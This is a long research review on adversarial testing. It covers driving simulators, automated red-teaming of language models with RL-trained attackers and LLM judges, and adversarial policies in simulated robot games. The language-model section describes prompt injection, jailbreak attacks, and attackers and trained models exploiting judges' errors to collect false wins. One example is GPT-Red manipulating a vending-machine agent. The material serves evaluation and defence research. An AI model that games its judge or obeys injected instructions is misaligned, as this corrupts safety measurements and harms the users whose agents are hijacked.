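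The detailed simulators were too slow to rerun every test, so Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the simple and detailed simulators would agree. They used the detailed simulator only where the classifier predicted a disagreement or was unsure. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, with 31 per cent fewer detailed runs. But it also missed some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20 per cent failed in the detailed one in the emergency-braking scenario and 16 per cent in a lane-change scenario.

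*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* compared three simulators of similar capability, using neural networks that steer a car along a winding road. When the search used one simulator, 47 per cent of the failures sampled from it recurred in both of the others. When the search used two simulators together, 70 per cent recurred in the third. The first test was harder because failures had to recur in two simulators rather than one. If a failure has a 70 per cent chance of recurring in each simulator, independently, it has only a 49 per cent chance of recurring in two.

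How often a failure found in two simulators also occurred in a third varied with the tested network, too. Of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey agreed on, 99 per cent also occurred in Udacity for one network and 25 per cent for another. A tester therefore can't measure how reliable a pair of simulators is with one network and assume that the result holds for another.

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested whether combining results from two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, could predict failures in a third, Donkey. Donkey is a digital twin, a simulator built to match a particular vehicle, in this case a real one-sixteenth-scale electric car. They multiplied the failure probabilities from BeamNG and Udacity, so the combined score was high only if both probabilities were. They tested three steering networks, each with two kinds of camera image. The combined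 score predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, and BeamNG alone was slightly better in the other two. On one group of roads with three bends, the car failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, and the combined score correctly predicted that it would not fail in Donkey.

### Giving the other road users reactions

A failure can survive in two simulators because both run the same script. The next check replaces the scripted vehicles with ones that brake, swerve or wait in response to the tested car. This needs a model of how people react, which will have the gaps and errors of any behaviour prior. The scenario can also vary between runs, so the tester has to run it many times.

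Suppose the tested car pulls out in front of a van. A scripted van hits it, while a reactive van brakes and avoids the collision. The car pulled out too soon in both runs, but a tester who counted only collisions would wrongly clear it with the reactive van. The tester could detect the mistake by measuring how hard the van braked. If instead the tested car had stopped properly at a red light and the scripted van had run into it from behind, using a reactive van would remove a failure from which the tester learned little. The studies of inconsistent and disagreeing simulators did not isolate the effect of reactive traffic, so they give no figure for how many failures it removes.

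### A real car and a dummy pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took simulated scenarios to a test site in California. They built a digital copy of the site and simulated 1,294 versions of a scenario in which a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before stopping and how long she hesitated. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of her, which is about 40 centimetres from the front bumper. About 2 per cent of the simulated runs were unsafe.

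In seven scenarios chosen for the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road in front of a real car running the open-source driving program Apollo.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by safe scenarios | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe in 5 of 8 real runs, and those that were safe in simulation were also safe in 14 of 15. In one of the five unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy. The eight runs came from only two scenarios, and each scenario also produced at least one safe run, so a single run could easily have given the wrong answer. The one unsafe run of a scenario that had been safe in simulation was a near miss, in which the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85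 metres in simulation.

The car's logs show that Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. They also show that in four of the six unsafe runs it switched back and forth between giving way and overtaking, and in one it wrongly predicted that she would walk round the car. Fremont and colleagues give these causes only for the track runs, so the simulated failures may have had different causes.

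These scenarios came from random sampling, not from a trained adversary. Because an adversary also exploits the simulator's errors, a smaller share of its failures might occur outside the simulator. Few testers could check this with a large sample, because setting up the track took about eight people half a day and about 25 runs took another half day.

### When the second environment is the wrong one

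A failure that disappears on replay may still be real, because the error may lie in the second environment. Researchers classify such failures according to which environment they trust. Biagiola and colleagues treat the Donkey simulator as the ground truth, so they count a failure that occurs only in Donkey as a real one that the other simulators did not reproduce. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* gives three simulators, including Donkey, equal weight and treats the same failure as a quirk of the simulator.

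Sorokin and colleagues treat CARLA and BeamNG as correct, although other researchers found that both give inconsistent results. Since they ran each of the 592 scenarios only once per simulator, some of the disagreements between simulators may come from random variation within one of them. Running each scenario several times in both would let a tester compare failure rates to see whether the simulators differ.

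Requiring agreement also discards failures that only one simulator can represent. If the tested car crashes because it fails to recognise a pedestrian, a simulator that gives the car her exact position will never reproduce the crash. Requiring agreement can also let false failures through. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine, so an error in the engine could produce the same false failure in both.

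Even a track test can go wrong. The platform Fremont and colleagues used could not start the dummy automatically after a set delay, so somebody had to start it by hand when a countdown ended. To check whether timing explained the differences between the simulated and real runs, they simulated four track runs five times each, using measurements of what had actually happened. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by much more than they differed from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. If so, engineers could correct the simulator and run the scenario again.

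When a failure occurs in one simulator but not in another, a tester can compare the recordings to find where they diverge. If they first differ in the sensor readings, the tester can feed the readings from the failed run into the driving program. If the program drives on again, those readings are enough to cause the mistake, regardless of what happened in the second simulator. Engineers can then use a parked car and a dummy to test whether real sensors could produce such readings.

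## Language-model attackers and the judges that score them

The gap between simulation and reality is smaller in tests of chat models, because a chat model receives text in a test just as it does in use. But scoring is harder, because a judge has to read an answer to decide whether it gives real help with a crime, whereas a driving simulator detects a collision by checking whether two shapes overlap.

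Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the automated version, a language model acts as the adversary and learns by reinforcement:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the tested model to reveal a customer's address.
2. The attacker writes an input.
3. The tested model answers.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the answer and scores it.
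5. The training algorithm makes inputs that scored well more likely.

A popular training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the attacker write several inputs for the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is often the share of goals for which the judge recorded at least one success.

The attacker's reward depends on the judge's score, not on actual harm. If the judge wrongly flags an answer, the attacker gets the same reward as for a real failure, and training reinforces the input that produced the answer.

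### Why most recorded wins can be false

Suppose, using invented rates, that 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of successes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 20 successes, of which the judge flags 18, and 980 failures, of which it flags 49. Only 18 of the 67 flagged attempts, or about 27 per cent, are real successes, although the judge classifies about 95 per cent of all attempts correctly.

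Repeated attempts make false wins more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of failures as wins and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false win in 50 failed attempts at the same goal is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that even a judge with a 1 per cent error rate would record a false win for 39.5 per cent of such goals. Real errors are rarely independent, because similar answers tend to mislead a judge in the same way, so false wins would be concentrated on some goals.

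A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship

recorded rate = d · s + f · (1 − s),

where s is the true success rate, d the share of successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Solving for s gives

s = (recorded rate − f) / (d − f).

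In the example, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) gives the true 2 per cent. But a tester who assumed f was 4 per cent would get 3.1 per cent, and one who assumed 6 per cent would get 0.8 per cent. To estimate f to within one percentage point, a tester would have to label about 1,800 failed answers by hand.

The problem also grows as the tested models improve. If developers cut the attacker's true success rate tenfold, to 0.2 per cent, the recorded rate falls only from 6.7 to 5.2 per cent, and fewer than 4 per cent of the recorded wins are genuine.

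### How training finds the judge's mistakes

So far the error rates have stayed fixed, but training can raise them by changing what the attacker writes. Suppose one kind of input never causes harm, but the judge wrongly flags the answer to it 60 per cent of the time. All other attempts keep the rates from the first example. The table shows the results of 1,000 attempts as the attacker uses this kind of input more often.

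| Share of attempts using the misleading input | Recorded wins | Genuine wins among them | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 50% | 334 | 9 | 2.7% |
| 90% | 547 | 2 | 0.3% |

A tester who watched only the recorded wins would see an attacker getting steadily better.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which of a judge's mistakes a model will find in training, though it studies judges of mathematics answers, not red-teaming. Some of these judges accept a single opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. Lyu and colleagues calculated each such pattern's "exposure" by multiplying how often a small language model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. They then trained the model with the judge's verdict as its only reward.

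The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. Auditing the judge alone is therefore not enough to predict which pattern an attacker will exploit.

A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily offer more protection either. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge that was 97.9 per cent accurate in all three runs, but exploited one that was 93.3 per cent accurate in only one of three. Blocking a single pattern didn't help much. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with the first exploited pattern ruled out, the model exploited a different one, only 10 training steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

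All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Honest answers to these rarely earn a reward, so under GRPO the reward for a false win is far above its group's average. An attacker facing a well-defended model is probably in a similar position, because real successes are rare there too. But the model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training. Three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. The study is therefore better evidence about which flaw a model will learn to exploit than about how often this will happen.

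*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on answers that several attacks had drawn from four models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' results were close to chance. These results understate the judges' accuracy in everyday use, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the many refusals that this first judge had classified correctly. The results still matter for red-teaming, because flagged answers are the ones that count as wins for the attacker.

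The same study followed several attacks as they optimised their inputs and found that the share of answers people rated harmful stayed largely flat. In one comparison, the attack with the highest recorded success rate had the lowest rate after a correction for false wins. That attack generates up to 10,000 answers per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding another judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) calls the exploitation of imperfect judges a fundamental challenge for this kind of training. The researchers trained their attacker with one judge, then evaluated it with a different judge and with people. The human ratings are the stronger check, since two language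 models may make the same mistakes.

Human labelers also need a definition of success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the instructions would not have worked. This suits a developer who wants to know whether the model refuses, but someone estimating real damage would have to count answers with unworkable instructions differently.

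### What two success rates have in common

People use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They compare a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one.

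A published comparison of two attacks reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For each request, the attack with the higher rate generated 392 answers and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other generated a single answer. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of success per try, it has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between the attacks may therefore come largely from the number of tries.

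To test how much repetition achieves on its own, Chouldechova and colleagues sent one model 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers very random. The judge recorded at least one success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, which used a different judge, the best attack scored 88 per cent and most of the other attacks scored below 60 per cent.

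Some of those 160 requests were also not harmful. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly have led to a breach of the policy it was meant to test. A model does nothing wrong by answering a harmless request, so even a perfectly accurate record of whether it complied would be a misleading measure of safety.

The judge can also distort a comparison when everything else matches. In an invented example from the same paper, two systems each fail in exactly half of the attempts, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time about both, but its errors on one differ in kind from its errors on the other. The first two columns of figures below follow from the numbers Chouldechova and colleagues give.

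| | Successes detected | Failures wrongly flagged | True success rate | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

System B looks clearly less safe, although the only difference is how accurately the judge scores its answers. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack, which studies rarely do.

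Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge affects measured success rates. They ran eight published attacks on three small models, with 50 requests each, and scored the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimates how risky the answer is. The third judge, a version of the language model Qwen3, uses written criteria to judge whether the answer is specific and convincing. The table shows average success rates for three of the attacks and for all eight.

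| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-based attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation-based attack ranks first under two of the scoring methods and last under the third. The researchers looked at 50 of its final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier is more lenient than Qwen3 on this attack but much harsher on DeepInception, so the judges differ in more than overall strictness.

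The ranking also changed with the number of candidate answers allowed per request. With the original settings, an attack that rewrites requests beat DeepInception by 64 to 32 per cent on one model. When both attacks were limited to five answers per request, DeepInception won by 66 to 16 per cent. The limit also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

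Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual answers, so they could show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. They also ran the full experiment only once, and some of the attacks used the same Qwen3 model that later judged them. They advise stating what counts as a success, giving competing attacks the same number of answers, testing unmodified requests with that same number, and checking the judge's verdicts against people's.

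### Penalties for nonsense and rewards for variety

Early work on attackers trained by reinforcement learning focused on the inputs rather than the judge. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) say in *RedRFT* that an attacker that has found a few high-scoring inputs tends to repeat them. The basic score also did not require those inputs to make sense.

Researchers added terms to the reward to deal with this. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gave the attacker one bonus for randomness and another for inputs unlike its earlier ones, alongside a KL penalty of the kind used for driving adversaries. Later methods set a limit on gibberish:

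maximise (judge's score + λ × novelty), subject to average gibberish ≤ τ,

where λ sets the value of novelty and τ is the most nonsense that the tester will tolerate. A separate classifier measures the gibberish. Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier studies still included nonsensical inputs when they reported their results. Their own benchmark counts an input only if the answer is toxic enough and the input itself is readable enough.

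These remedies address how the inputs look, which is weak evidence of whether a win is genuine. An answer that translates the request back into English, for example, is readable. The gibberish classifier and the measure of novelty are also fallible judges. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model learning to solve arithmetic problems received extra reward for varied answers. It learned to give the correct solution and then add random text. The researchers then made the bonus depend on how closely the answer resembled the question, and the model added random text superficially related to the question.

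Recent systems rely more on rules about what counts as a valid attack. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses a classifier to check that an input still serves its assigned goal, and measures variety only against other inputs that pass. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) scores a successful attack at 0.2, a failed one at 0 and a badly formatted one at −0.2, so the attacker scores better with a failed attack than with an unusable one.

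Another way to get variety is to change the tested model. *Active Attacks* (2025) periodically retrains it to resist the inputs found so far, so those inputs stop earning a reward and the attacker has to find different ones. But the tester then gets weaknesses from several successive models, and would need to check which weaknesses the original model also has.

Bonuses for variety are still in use. *CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards variety in the attacker's strategy and in the content of its conversations. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, such a bonus improved the attacker's success on tasks it wasn't trained on in one setting, but made training collapse in another.

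### A bank checks its own reward

A study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the reward its main subject. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that screen what goes into and comes out of a language model. In early tests, manual checks had shown that the reward overstated the number of real breaches. They set three requirements for a reward:

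- **Informativeness.** Stronger attacks must score higher than weaker ones. The attacker writes twelve inputs for each goal, and if all twelve get the same score it has nothing to learn from. The judge therefore gives graded scores, and training skips groups with almost no variation.
- **Reward validity.** A win must reflect what the guardrail did, not a breakdown in the test. If the tested system returns nothing, or the program can't read the judge's output, the attempt counts as a failed attack and training leaves it out.
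- **Goal integrity.** The attack must have achieved the goal it was given. Suppose the goal is to obtain a cake recipe, and the answer contains somebody's telephone number but no recipe. The disclosure may be a serious fault, but it isn't a success at this goal.

The researchers then measured two checks. One applies when the tested system is a detector of personal information. The attacker must include a given item, such as a telephone number, in a text without the detector noticing. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, a missed detection doesn't show that the detector failed. A simple text search would catch this, but it would also reject legitimate disguises such as unusual characters.

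On 800 examples written by attackers, four ways of checking whether the item was present made the following errors:

| Check | Accepts attacks without the item | Rejects attacks that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier language-model check | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Text recognition and matching | 5.0% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Jev | 2.5% | 3.0% |

Opus 4.8 is a general language model from Anthropic, and Jev is a commercial "decision model", which picks a verdict instead of writing text. Jev's error rates are low, but an attacker could still exploit them. If an honest attempt gets past the detector 2 per cent of the time, an attacker would score slightly better by cheating. It could always leave the item out, which would get past Jev 2.5 per cent of the time and give the detector nothing to find.

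The other check is whether the answer broke the specific policy being tested. The researchers picked out 274 wins recorded by the judge, Opus 4.8, in which its explanation suggested a different offence. One researcher reviewed all 274 and concluded that none had achieved the goal. Jev, which is given the policy text, rejected 223 (81.4 per cent).

Jev still accepted 51 of the 274 false wins, and its 81.4 per cent rejection rate may overstate how well it detects them. The 274 cases include no genuine wins, so they don't test whether Jev can tell genuine wins from false ones. A judge that rejects many wins in general will also reject many false ones. On a broader set of recorded conversations, Jev rejected about a third of the wins that Opus had credited, though some of those were presumably false.

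A judge that agrees with the existing one still needs such a test. A small model called Laya agreed with Opus's verdicts 52.7 per cent of the time before it was trained on them and 92.3 per cent afterwards. Opus made all 274 mistakes, so Laya may have learned to make them too. Liu and colleagues did not test it on those cases.

The researchers acknowledge the study's other limits. The data come from one financial company, and a single author reviewed the false wins. The researchers selected cases that already looked suspicious, so the study gives no estimate of how common such errors are. They also tested the judges only on recorded conversations, so nobody yet knows whether an attacker trained with a better judge would find more real faults.

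### What GPT-Red may alter

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) described a much larger system, an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Its main task is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's request.

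An attacker in a simulated task could cheat by changing things that no outsider controls, such as how the agent's search tool works. Wallace and colleagues therefore limit what it can change. In a typical task it can edit one tool result, or a few files that don't require special privileges. It cannot edit files that hold the user's standing instructions. Some tasks also require the altered text to keep the expected format or stay under a length limit.

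Ordinary programs and language models check whether each attack is valid before the reward is calculated. An invalid attack earns zero reward, even if it succeeds against the tested model.

Wallace and colleagues add two filters for attempts to obtain forbidden answers in a chat. One rejects inputs that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would tell the user nothing new. The other rejects inputs that don't resemble a plausible conversation. This second filter serves some of the same purpose as the old gibberish penalty, but an input must pass it to earn any reward, whereas a high score could outweigh the penalty.

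Wallace and colleagues report that they "qualitatively assess" these checks and find them highly effective, but they give no error rates, so readers cannot do the kind of calculation that the bank's figures allow. Some false wins got past the checks, as the paper's own examples show. In one task, the rules forbade symbols and pictograms, but the program that checked the answers also rejected Chinese characters. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program recorded a violation. The researchers describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attackers.

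This also affects the results, because one of the benchmarks used to compare OpenAI's newer and older models consists of attacks that exploit ambiguities in the task or the reward. A failure on this benchmark may reflect the scoring more than the model, as with the passing attack in Go, and so may an improvement from the older models to the newer ones.

GPT-Red gets varied attacks mainly by training against many models. Attackers trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many models, each resistant to different things, the attacker had to find each one's particular weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine models did not always work on the other eight. We would expect this if the attacks were tailored to individual models, but a low transfer rate alone can't show that the original wins were genuine.

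Better evidence comes from a test outside the simulation. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and also offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone could confirm these results from the prices and orders, without relying on a judge's opinion of a text.

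In the opposite case, attacks almost never succeed. The researchers replayed a public collection of human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, a model trained to resist GPT-Red, and the grader recorded one success. Someone read the answer and found that the grader had made a mistake.

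## When a bizarre failure is still evidence of a fault

A mistaken judge can record a failure where there was none, but a tester can also dismiss a real failure because it looks absurd. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, simulated robots that could run, kick and wrestle lost to opponents that lay on the ground and flailed.

The games came from a team at OpenAI. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid robot takes a penalty and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line, and a blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids wrestle in a round arena. Each robot's network receives data about that robot's joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

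The OpenAI team had trained the robots by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million, about 1.5 to 3 per cent as many. The adversaries started with random networks and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

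In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up, yet it won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for an ordinary blocker. It lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stayed on the ground. In Sumo Humans, where a fallen wrestler loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the arena. One opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other opponents, the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than ordinary wrestlers did.

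Not every unfamiliar opponent confused the tested robots. An opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force each won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend, where the keeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score.

### Hiding the adversary

To find out how the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left the runner's network unchanged. The table gives the opponent's share of wins.

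| | Ordinary blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that can see its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner that cannot | 78% | 1% at most |

The runner did worse when it could not see an ordinary blocker, but won 99 per cent of games when it could not see the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw, not because it got in the runner's way.

The test also shows that the runner could have avoided the failure. When it cannot see its opponent, it wins at least 85 percentage points more often against this adversary. The same body can play this way, so regret is at least that large. Lying down is an odd way to stop a runner, but the fault is real because the runner only had to keep running.

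Gleave and colleagues also recorded the network's activations, the values its units compute to produce an action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent, then measured how probable the activations from other games were under that model. The adversary produced the least probable activations. An opponent that moved randomly produced activations only slightly more probable, yet it almost never beat the runner, so unusual activations alone don't explain the falls.

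In an interview with Daniel Filan, Gleave offered a best guess at the cause. The way a goalkeeper faces may predict where it will dive, so a kicker could learn to adjust its step in response. That adjustment would be useful in ordinary games, but because it has no sensible limit, a keeper in an extreme pose might make the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance.

A later experiment gives some support to the idea that networks learn responses they would be better off without. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, could not find a successful adversary in Simple Push, a game in which one player must work out which of two landmarks is the other's target. The attack worked once they let each player send the other one of 50 symbols at every step. The symbols affected neither movement nor reward, so a perfect player would ignore the ones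 it received.

### The argument that any failure counts

Gleave told Filan that people wrongly take such results to be only about security. Similar situations could arise by chance, he said, and the failures show that engineers don't understand what their policies are doing. Spelled out, the argument for taking every failure seriously has three premises:

1. The adversary caused the failure by legal actions, meaning ones that the real environment would allow.
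2. Somebody could cause it on purpose, or chance could.
3. The cause also operates in ordinary cases.

The conclusion is that the failure reveals a fault that matters outside the test, but the argument doesn't need all three premises. If somebody could cause the failure, the failure itself is a danger. Even if nobody lies down in front of the robot again, the cause is worth repairing if it also does harm in ordinary cases.

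The premise about legal actions is well supported here, except in sumo. The adversary had the same kind of body as an ordinary opponent, could not push its limbs through each other, and could change the runner's input only by moving. An attacker who adds arbitrary noise to a camera image has much more freedom. In sumo, the OpenAI team had counted a game as a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues changed the rule to give the win to the wrestler still standing. Some of the adversary's sumo victories may therefore depend on the new rule, although the falls do not.

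Moves that are legal in a simulator may also be impossible or harmless outside it. The runner received its opponent's exact joint positions, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from a camera. Nobody has shown that a person could make a real robot fall by lying down in a particular pose.

The premise that somebody or something could cause the failure covers two very different possibilities, an adversary and chance. Chance looks unlikely here, because random flailing hardly ever beat the runner. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026) reports a similar gap between random and chosen disturbances. Its simulated lander had trained with random disturbances, but it performed significantly worse when an adversary chose disturbances within the same limits.

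A few malicious people are enough to change the calculation, as they were for the hesitating pedestrian. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful pose occurs by chance in one encounter in ten million, and that the robot then fails 86 per cent of the time. A tester should expect about 0.09 failures in a million encounters. If one person in ten thousand has learned the pose and uses it, the expected number rises to 86. Whether the premise holds for this failure therefore depends mostly on whether the developers expect attackers and whether those attackers can practise. With a copy of the robot's network, anyone could train an adversary at home. Without one, they would need millions of steps of play against the robot, which its owner could notice or limit.

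Some strange failures could more plausibly happen by chance. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controller of a four-legged robot that had been on a mission in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. Their adversary issued walking commands and falsified the robot's estimate of its tilt by up to 3 degrees. This made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. When they limited the false tilt to 2 degrees, the robot stayed upright.

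During an ordinary indoor walk, the error in the robot's tilt estimate reached almost 3 degrees, and such errors grow on slippery or uneven ground. The attack therefore used errors of a realistic size. But it needed them to occur in a particular order and alongside particular commands, and the researchers don't estimate how often this would happen by accident.

They did compare chance, people and a trained adversary on a simpler controller in simulation. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to make the robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Three succeeded. A learned adversary limited to the same maximum force as the random pushes succeeded every time. People trying to make the robot fall were therefore not much of a threat without a trained adversary, at least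 within five minutes.

The premise that the cause operates in ordinary cases could mean only that the same part of the network is active in ordinary games, or, more strongly, that this part also causes ordinary failures. The masking test supports the weaker reading, because the runner uses its opponent's position against ordinary blockers too. It does not support the stronger reading, because the runner does better against an ordinary blocker when it can see the blocker. Responding to the opponent's position therefore helps on balance in ordinary games, though it may still do harm in some of them.

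### What a repair can cost

One reason to ignore such failures is that testers have limited time, and an imperfect agent has more faults than its developers can repair. Gleave told Filan that he had some sympathy for the tested robots. If an opponent could erase his memory after every game of chess and play him again and again, he said, it would probably find a way to make him do something incredibly stupid. A single failure of this kind is little evidence of how well an agent plays, and an engineer who spends a month on it has a month less to work on failures involving hesitating pedestrians.

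Repairs can also make ordinary performance worse. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversary, which cut the adversary's wins from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. Even when the retraining included games against the ordinary blocker, that blocker won 57 per cent of games, up from 48.

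These numbers allow a rough calculation of when the repair is worthwhile. If a share a of the runner's opponents are this adversary and the rest are ordinary blockers, the runner loses the following percentage of its games:

before retraining: 87a + 48(1 − a)

after retraining: 10a + 57(1 − a)

The two are equal when a is about 0.105. The repair therefore pays only if more than one opponent in ten is this adversary.

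Even that is optimistic, because Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the original had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the original had confused it without ever touching it. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) takes this change of method as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust.

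Training an agent against more opponents makes it harder to beat, but adversaries can still learn to beat it. Czempin and Gleave trained agents against populations of up to 80 opponents in Laser Tag, a game in which two players try to hit each other with a beam of light. An adversary needed almost twice as many steps to start beating the agent trained against the largest population as it needed against an agent trained by self-play. The defence used about 80 times as much computing, and adversaries that kept training still won eventually. New attacks also kept appearing after repairs to Go programs.

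Retraining a car on unavoidable collisions can worsen its ordinary driving. *From Attacks to Curricula* explains that the car gets the same large penalty whatever it does, so it cannot learn which action was better and may become overly cautious everywhere.

These objections are strongest where attackers are unlikely and the failure has no connection with ordinary use. They are weaker where a single failure could kill someone, because a small loss of ordinary performance may then be acceptable. Both sides need to know whether the fault behind the strange failure also causes harm in ordinary cases.

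### Retraining as a test

To find out whether a strange failure and an ordinary one have a common cause, a tester can retrain the agent on the adversary's scenarios and measure it on cases the adversary did not produce. If the cause is shared, repairing the strange failure should also reduce the ordinary one. For a fair comparison, another copy of the agent should get the same amount of extra training without an adversary.

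Better results on new scenarios from the same adversary prove little, because the agent may only have learned that adversary's habits. Suppose an adversary always cuts in from the left. A car could learn to brake whenever a vehicle appears on its left. It would then pass every new test from this adversary but remain just as vulnerable to vehicles that cut in from the right.

Shi and colleagues produced this result on purpose. They let an adversary push a simulated robot sideways in only one direction, and retrained the robot until it could cope. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions, and it made the robot fall again, mainly by pushing from the side that the training had left out. The strength of the training attacks can also matter. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that trained against attacks of one fixed strength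 resisted attacks of that strength, but not attacks that were much weaker or stronger.

### Adversaries modelled on real crashes

*RCG* (2025) tests cars on scenarios from several sources. Its method changes how the generators CAT and SEAL choose the adversary's path. A traffic model proposes 32 paths, and the method keeps the six that come closest to the tested car, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. It uses a similarity measure learned from everyday traffic and from 144 crashes filmed by surveillance cameras. The researchers had left out crashes that nobody could have avoided.

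They trained cars with each generator and tested them in seven settings. Two of the settings are unmodified recordings of real traffic, one ordinary and one selected for danger. The other five contain scenarios altered by GOOSE (another generator), CAT, SEAL and the new versions of CAT and SEAL. All figures are percentages.

| Trained with | Success, ordinary recordings | Success, dangerous recordings | Success, all seven | Crashes, all seven | Left the road, all seven |
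|---|---|---|---|---|---|
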